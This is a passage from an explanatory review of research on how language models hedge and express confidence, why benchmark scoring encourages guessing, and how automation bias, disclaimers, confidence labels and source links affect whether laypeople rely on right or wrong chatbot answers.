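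A mismatch with human usage would matter less if each model used its hedges consistently, because users could learn its habits. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated each model's internal confidence from repeated answers, averaged it for each hedge, and checked how well that average predicted the model's internal confidence when it used the same hedge on new questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on questions of a different kind. A user who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" about history, for example, could badly misjudge its confidence when it uses the same word about medicine.

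The models' hedges ranked in a fairly similar order from task to task, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A layperson can therefore probably learn something from whether a model hedged, but not much from whether it wrote "possibly" or "probably".

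Asking a model for a number instead does not reliably help. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to rate its confidence as a number. It tended to choose 5, the top of the scale, whatever the question. The best models in ConfidenceBench gave much more informative percentages, so the usefulness of a number depends heavily on the model.

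Terranova and colleagues tested models in seven languages and found them best calibrated in English, although the difference from French was not significant on most measures. They also asked native speakers how confident hedged answers sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest as less confident. Only seven to ten people judged each language, and a model wrote the phrases separately for each one, so the differences may be partly due to the phrases themselves. Still, a person who asks in Hindi can't assume that a hedge conveys the same confidence as its English translation.

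### Why models guess

Models could avoid many confident errors by replying "I don't know", but they often guess instead. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and partly to the tests that developers use to compare finished models.

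A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that has never read it can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with some small corrections, a model's rate of false statements after the first stage of training is at least twice the error rate it would have when sorting statements into true and false. The proof uses the model as a sorter by accepting any statement to which the model gives a high enough probability. If no sorter can tell the true birthday from the 364 false ones, the model can't reliably write the true one either.

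For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the text. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but a small town's unemployment rate in a given month is more like a birthday.

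*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a simpler version of this result. "Calibrated" in the title refers to the probabilities that the model gives to pieces of text, so the paper does not show that good calibration in general is a problem. A model whose text probabilities match its training material has to spread them over many plausible birthdays, and will therefore write false ones. Later training can teach it to write "I don't know" instead. Those probabilities then match the training material less closely, but the reply is more honest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues, in plainer language, that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

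Most popular tests of AI models encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet it scored slightly lower.

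Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing, a model whose chance of being right is p can expect:

p − (1 − p) × L

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining to answer scores 0, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9.

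The researchers tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Judging from the reported scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would accept this trade-off for medical questions, but a developer who looked only at the usual accuracy score would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

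Stating the penalty made the models abstain more often, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A layperson who types "only answer if you are 90% sure" is asking a model to abstain in the same way, and these models did so too rarely. Newer models may do better. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that few real users state how serious an error would be. The same person might accept a guess about who directed a film but not about the dose of a medicine.

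### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Another approach is to let the model answer and train it to use a hedge that matches its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this without checking whether the answers are true. They ask a model the same question ten times and, for each answer, calculate the share of the others that are consistent with it. They convert that share into a phrase, using published research on how people interpret such phrases, so that 80% to 90% becomes "very likely" and 40% to 55% becomes "possible". A second model works the phrase into the answer. They then train the first model on the rewritten answers until it produces suitable hedges by itself in a single answer.

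The researchers scored how well a model's hedges matched its internal confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.52 before the training. Telling it to express its uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and the training raised it to 0.78. The share of right answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The improvement carried over to two sets of questions not used in training.

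A faithful hedge can still misstate how likely an answer is to be correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, this method trains it to call that answer certain. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in Humanity's First Exam were wrong answers it gave repeatedly, so faithful hedging might miss many of the mistakes that the best models still make. Eikema and colleagues tested only small models on short factual questions, most of which could be answered with a single claim. An explanation of a blood test may contain a dozen claims, each needing its own hedge.

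The trained model can also give odd answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have done so. This correctly conveyed the model's low confidence in the name, but "I don't know" would have served the reader better.

### What readers conclude

Readers may overlook even a suitable hedge amid the rest of the reply. To measure perceived confidence, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 American participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, each with a short explanation, and estimate the probability that the answer was right. Participants couldn't see the model's internal confidence.

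When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, while the models' internal confidence would have done so 75% to 78% of the time. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

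In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People sensibly gave lower ratings when the opening was less certain, but they also gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies, which contained only the answer and the hedge, had 9. The extra words made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that misreads a blood test in five paragraphs may therefore seem more reliable than one that makes the same mistake in a sentence.

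The study's questions probably exaggerated how much people overestimate chatbots in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Current models would do much better, so a reader who assumed most answers were right would be mistaken less often. The effect of length is less likely to depend on the choice of questions, but the study did not test it with current models.

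When the researchers looked only at ratings in which the opening words happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were much closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this from existing ratings, and no participant had used a chatbot that always chose matching words. Matching words also did not help people choose better answers of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Participants could sometimes recognise a doubtful answer, but most did not know enough about the subject to replace it with a better one.

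## Why non-experts accept wrong answers

Automation bias is psychologists' name for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. They studied it long before chatbots existed, mostly in aircraft cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

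Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as taking a dose that a chatbot got wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if a chatbot explains the cholesterol result in a lab report but leaves out a dangerously high potassium level two lines below, a patient who reads only the explanation will probably miss the potassium.

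### The flight simulator experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that signalled when to press, and the rest had only the gauges and the map.

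The researchers told the first group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid sometimes failed. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six it gave no prompt when it should have, and on the other six it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%). Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. On average, they underestimated how often the aid flagged events, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. Students who missed more events agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility.

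In Skitka's report, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events and students without it to 83.7. According to the published abstract, the students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gains and losses would have cancelled out at a failure rate of about one event in five.

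Skitka offered several explanations in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). People like to save effort, and they tend to work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer. They may also treat the computer as an authority cleverer than they are.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central role in both, because people with several things to do stop watching the part the machine handles. They found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals.

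Clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the field, according to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, as reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). This is far below the students' 65%, but the two figures measure different things. The clinicians had already reached a correct judgement before the computer contradicted it, whereas the students had not necessarily looked at the gauges.

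### When the user has no gauge

The students could have caught every wrong recommendation by glancing at another part of the screen. A patient who asks a chatbot about ferritin usually has no such easy check. She would have to find another source, understand it, and decide which to believe if the two disagreed. Some of what looks like automation bias in chatbot users may therefore be a sensible response to not knowing enough to judge the answer. If the chatbot is right nine times out of ten and she would otherwise have to guess, accepting its answer is reasonable.

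Omission errors are also harder to notice in prose. In the simulator, the message box was empty when the aid had nothing to report, which could prompt a cautious student to check the gauges. A chatbot's explanation of a laboratory report can leave out the potassium result and still read like a complete account.

The effect of fluent writing is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues come close. Longer explanations made readers more confident, but the experiments varied only the length of the text, not its fluency.

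### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who can't check an answer can still decline to rely on it. Admitting "I don't know" is often what leads a layperson to consult a doctor or a statistician. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how the availability of AI advice affects whether people admit this.

The five experiments had 3,132 participants. Each participant received six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could skip any of them. Some participants could also ask a language model, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

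In the first experiment, participants without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Access to the model also made people less accurate. Across the groups with no money at stake, participants with access got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The advice must therefore have led some people to abandon answers they would have got right, as well as to replace blank answers with wrong ones. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with access averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

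Paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked for advice less often and were right more often. But even with a reminder of the payments beside every question, those with access to the model declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. Advice also affected people who had not asked for it. When it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and no money was at stake, participants declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the model.

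The model in these experiments was nearly always wrong by design, so the results do not show that an ordinary chatbot makes people less accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone who replaced "I don't know" with one of those models' answers would often have gained a correct answer. The researchers did not test whether people give up "I don't know" as often when the advice is usually right, but it seems unlikely that more reliable advice would make them more hesitant to answer. The danger is greatest for questions that nobody can answer from the available data, such as the combined median income of two towns, because "I don't know" is the correct reply.

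### Which errors untrained readers catch

Having the source at hand helps people catch some errors much more than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 American participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure attributed to an AI system, which participants had to judge as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Each screen also listed the rules for a valid figure, such as that it had to cover the whole company.

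Participants caught 82% of the figures that contained a slip such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the rules. Participants could find the first two kinds of mistake by comparing numbers, but to find the third they had to understand what the number measured. Many of the errors chat interfaces make with statistics are of this third kind. A café owner could confirm that 4.2% appears in an official table without realising that it describes the wrong area for her purpose.

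Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct answer. To see that one company's figure was right, participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% handled the figure correctly.

Nearly half the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with more favourable views of AI missed more of the errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more of the right answers. Scepticism helped in this test because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, but it would help less with a chatbot that was usually right.

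Beck and colleagues asked half of the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants accepted more of the wrong figures but also more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already trying and the tables were difficult. Chatbot users are in a similar position to the participants who had to supply a figure, since if they reject an answer they have to find another.

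### Explanations that persuade

A prose explanation gives readers fewer definite items to compare than a table does. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same replies from three chatbots to 30 questions posted on an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, rating ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally.

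This is only a hint because there were so few raters. The ten laypeople were all university students or graduates, with an average age of about 25. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and urgency, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the replies were. A layperson might therefore rate three replies as equally clear while knowing that they could differ in accuracy. For Gemini, laypeople tended to trust replies more when physicians considered them more accurate. For ChatGPT, however, laypeople found the replies that physicians rated as more accurate and complete harder to understand, so a layperson who prefers the clearest reply may not get the best one.

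*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that persuasive writing can also mislead people with medical training. The study recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read a language model's analysis and could then change their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but on average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases.

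One question concerned a patient with earwax who could hear well. The model's analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, and a participant switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The model emphasized this remote possibility so much that the participant felt obliged to act on it, although its analysis was not exactly false. Cheng and colleagues call this rhetorical misalignment, meaning that the way a model presents information leads to a worse decision than the information itself would justify.

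The results partly support this idea. Participants who began with a right answer changed it to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong, and still did so 5.6% of the time when the model was right. The model's wording might explain the second figure, since factual errors in its conclusion can't. But people also change right answers when they simply think again, and the study had no group that reconsidered without reading an analysis. The low starting score suggests that many participants were not experienced doctors. Nobody changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading an analysis by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants did so in 6.6% of cases after reading one by the worst of the small models.

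### Are non-experts more susceptible?

It seems obvious that wrong answers mislead laypeople more easily than specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes some of the best evidence, a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

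| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have noticed how much the groups differed. When the suggestions were wrong, experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

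Rosbach and colleagues also found that people with more experience relied less on AI. They asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In about 7% of cases, participants abandoned a correct estimate after wrong AI advice, although the AI improved accuracy overall. Everyone relied on it more under time pressure.

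Other evidence suggests that expertise sometimes offers no protection against wrong answers. Aviation Today reports that when a warning system in a flight simulator falsely announced an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators that could confirm a fire, and in a questionnaire afterwards the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one. Similarly, *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

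Part of the disagreement comes from treating experience with the subject and experience with the machine as the same thing. Knowing the subject helps a person spot a wrong answer, but familiarity with the machine may make this harder, because people get used to it being right. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes evidence for both effects, including a finding that familiarity with a technology can lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts. A person who has asked a chatbot hundreds of questions may have no experience with the subject.

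Specialists also tend to have less time for each check. A radiologist may have dozens of images to get through, while a patient can spend the whole evening on one result. This extra time should help laypeople catch errors that anyone can see, such as a wrong date or a figure from the neighbouring column, but it will not help much if they don't know what to look for. The claim that non-experts are more susceptible is therefore most convincing for errors in meaning, which untrained readers caught only 31% of the time in the emissions experiment.

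Few studies directly compare experts with laypeople. The mammogram and pathology studies included no laypeople. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, cite a study of AI advice in clinical decisions in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations. They expect the problem to be greater among laypeople checking their own symptoms, but their experiment did not compare the two groups.

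Specialists may do better with AI than alone, even when automation bias persists. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Overreliance therefore accounted for errors in a little under 2% of the readings, while AI lowered the overall error rate by about 9 percentage points.

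### When people ignore good advice

Besides accepting wrong answers (overreliance), people also often reject or ignore right ones (underreliance). In the study by Cheng and colleagues, when the model was right, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one only 36.4% of the time. Participants in the Oxford trial often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer.

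Researchers can measure how far people move towards advice when the answer is a number. They divide the change in a person's estimate by the change that full acceptance would have required:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone expects a flood repair to cost £4,000, a chatbot estimates £6,000, and the person settles on £4,600. The person has moved £600 across a £2,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite about the same average for advice in general. That is usually too low, because when two independent estimates are about equally good, it is best to average them. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which family doctors who received AI estimates of cancer risk gave them an average weight of about 0.54. For a layperson who knows very little about a subject, even 0.5 may be too low if the advice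 is good.

People also treat advice differently when it agrees with them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses, and then listen to a recorded recommendation they believed came from an AI system. When the recommendation contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time. When it agreed with them, they almost never changed their diagnosis and became more confident in it.

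The participants came mostly from the researchers' own networks. The study also did not score any diagnosis as correct, so it can't show whether changing a diagnosis was wise. But it suggests that a chatbot can do harm without changing anyone's mind, by agreeing with a person's wrong first guess and making them surer of it. The report Joe Riley sent to his oncologist may have had this effect on Riley.

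People can also lose trust in a tool and abandon it after a minor mistake that they would forgive in a human adviser, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

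The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so more errors reduced reliance only slightly. Someone who expected the tool to succeed nine times out of ten could have bid up to 45 cents, so the group that saw one failure seems to have undervalued it. The group that saw five failures bid close to the 25 cents that a 50% success rate would justify. These comparisons are rough because participants also had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their ability to do so.

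These participants could see every failure because the intended diagram appeared beside the result. A person who asks a chatbot about a blood test seldom gets such a comparison. If a wrong answer causes no harm, or the harm appears months later with no apparent cause, the person's trust doesn't change. In the emissions experiment, people judged the later figures about the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong. This may be because many participants had not recognised the errors.

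### What a check is worth

People can reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones, so checking helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 90 are right. Someone who accepts them all ends up with 10 errors. A careful layperson might catch half of the wrong answers but reject 5% of the right ones. She would end up with 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 errors, which is hardly better than not checking. A specialist who catches 90% of the wrong answers and rejects 1% of the right ones would end up with 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 errors.

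This calculation counts a rejected right answer as an error, because the person then has to act without correct information. It also counts a caught wrong answer as a success, which can overstate how well laypeople do, because they may know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

If p is the share of answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers that the reader catches and r is the share of right answers that the reader rejects, checking reduces the number of errors when:

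(1 − p) × c > p × r

With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the reader's catch rate has to be more than nine times the rate of false rejections. The layperson in the example just manages this, since 50% is ten times 5%. With a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, the catch rate would have to be more than 49 times as high, and the same layperson would do harm by checking:

| Errors per 100 answers | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 98% of the time |
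|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 10 | 2 |
| Layperson checks | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Specialist checks | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Checking a chatbot's answers usefully takes more skill when the chatbot is more accurate. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a reader catches 31% of its wrong answers, as participants did with rule-breaking emissions figures. She would gain from checking only if she rejected fewer than about 3.4% of the right answers.

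The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful, though. If a patient wrongly rejects a correct dose and phones a pharmacist, she loses ten minutes. If she accepts a wrong dose, she may end up in hospital. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one. For every 100 answers from the chatbot that is right 98% of the time, accepting all of them causes 2 × 10 = 20 units of harm, while using the layperson's check causes 1 × 10 + 4.9 = 14.9. The check is therefore worthwhile for questions about doses, but not for lower-stakes questions such as what ferritin is.

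## Which warnings and signals help people rely on the right answers

Developers add warnings, confidence labels and source links so that people will check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. This works only if a signal makes people less likely to accept wrong answers by more than it does for right ones. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, a warning that only makes people reject more answers at random leads them to reject about nine more right answers for every additional wrong one.

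Many studies measure only trust, which falls whether people have become better at spotting errors or just warier of every answer. The more useful studies show people both right and wrong answers and count which ones they accept.

### Disclaimers and fuller warnings

Popular chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near their replies. Zhou and colleagues tested whether telling people more would work better. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the standard line. The other 384 first went through a set of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad reply to a health question, and explained what was wrong with it. Each set covered either the risks of language models in general or risks specific to health, and about half of the sets also explained how the models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

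Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, a moderate difference of just under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones did. Explaining how the models work did not significantly change trust.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. Their confidence rating was 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants commented that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The cards raised confidence only among people who already understood language models fairly well, and lowered it among people who dislike analytical thinking.

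Losing confidence may sometimes be an improvement. Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. But Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment can't show whether lower trust led to better decisions. It also had no group without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the standard one has any effect.

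*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how advice changed people's decisions. Its 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of jellybeans in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A disclaimer helped them judge when to follow the advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars. This may be because people can reread a logical argument to look for flaws, but have no way to check an estimate of 856 jellybeans. Most laypeople would probably also struggle to check a chatbot's reading of a ferritin result, so a disclaimer may not help them there either.

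Participants saw this disclaimer only a few times, but a regular user sees one every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer regardless of the risk. They may also take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

### Hedges

Much of the later work on hedges follows a 2024 experiment. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), for example, adapted its measures. In the 2024 experiment, 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw a chatbot's replies, half of which were wrong. People without the chatbot, who nearly always searched the web, got 74% of the questions right, while people who saw replies without hedges got 64%. Accuracy rose to 73% when half of the replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".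 It was 68% with the more impersonal "There is uncertainty, but it seems", an improvement over 64% that could be due to chance.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The improvement probably came from people becoming warier in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong but can do harm when most are right.

The hedges that models add on their own are somewhat informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. But 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who checked only hedged answers would have missed them.

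Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much hedges could help if they appeared in the right places. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI system chooses and places it. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the person's side, usually without seeing the board, and judged whether the system had picked the right piece. With the system's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not distinguish them from correct ones.

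The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. Participants now accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones. A signal should have this kind of selective effect, but the researchers had placed the hedges using their knowledge of which placements were wrong. When they instead based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people followed the hedges without making better decisions.

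Better hedging therefore depends mainly on whether the model can identify its own errors. The precise descriptions also helped, though less than the well-placed hedges, and a model can give them without identifying its errors. In a chat about statistics, the model could write "the unemployment rate for the whole county in March" instead of "the unemployment rate". A café owner who wants the figure for her town can then see that this one covers the whole county.

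### Confidence labels and highlighted words

A chat interface can also show confidence separately from the text. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each of a right or wrong reply. The reply explained how to look after a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong drug reply gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100. Some participants saw a label, percentage or phrase expressing high or low confidence.

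Participants rated replies marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. They also rated right replies 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as correctness did. The high-confidence label raised the ratings of both right and wrong replies. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to correctness, so accurate labels could still help. However, the result suggests that their effect would be small, and that an inaccurate label would do about as much harm as an accurate one would do good.

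In interviews, eight chatbot users also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had "double-checked". Someone who believes that will see no reason to check an answer labelled "85% confident", even though the label allows for a 15% chance of error.

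Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show which part of an answer is doubtful. Their 192 participants had university degrees but did not work in medicine. They answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model whose answers were wrong half the time. They could also open the model's links or search the web. The first group saw only the model's answers. The second also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments for and against, each with its own uncertainty score, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

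| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. The shaded words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps a few red words made the rest look verified, though the study did not test this. The shading is also easy to misread because it shows the model's uncertainty about a word, not whether the claim is true. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance of the three measures Bo and colleagues tested.

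The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the model, but it made them check less. They opened links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without an uncertainty display. They did search about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right, but their final answers were no better. A layperson's search does not always help. One participant who reported checking carefully and felt very confident got only half the questions right.

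The model, GPT-4o mini, often gave uncertainty scores that were too low, even for wrong answers. A newer model with better estimates might make the displays more useful, and the loss of outside checking would then matter less. But readers can't tell how good the estimates are.

### Source links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that links to sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. A link lets the reader check the answer against something outside the model, whereas a confidence score is another output of the same system.

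But people often don't open the links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from chatbots with poor references. The study was very small and its questions were easy, such as why leaves change colour. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment opened links much more often, so people may check more when the question seems important and the links are prominent.

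Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users about how they check answers. Only 14 always checked, and 39 never did. The most common method was looking for more information online, followed by reviewing the chatbot's sources. Few users asked the chatbot how confident it was.

Links can influence readers even when they don't open them. In the screenshot experiment, people trusted replies with source icons more than replies with confidence percentages, although they couldn't open the sources. To one interviewee, a link made it seem as if the system "did research". The interviewees preferred to see an excerpt from the source next to the claim it supported. This would save them a click, but they would still have to trust the chatbot to choose a representative passage.

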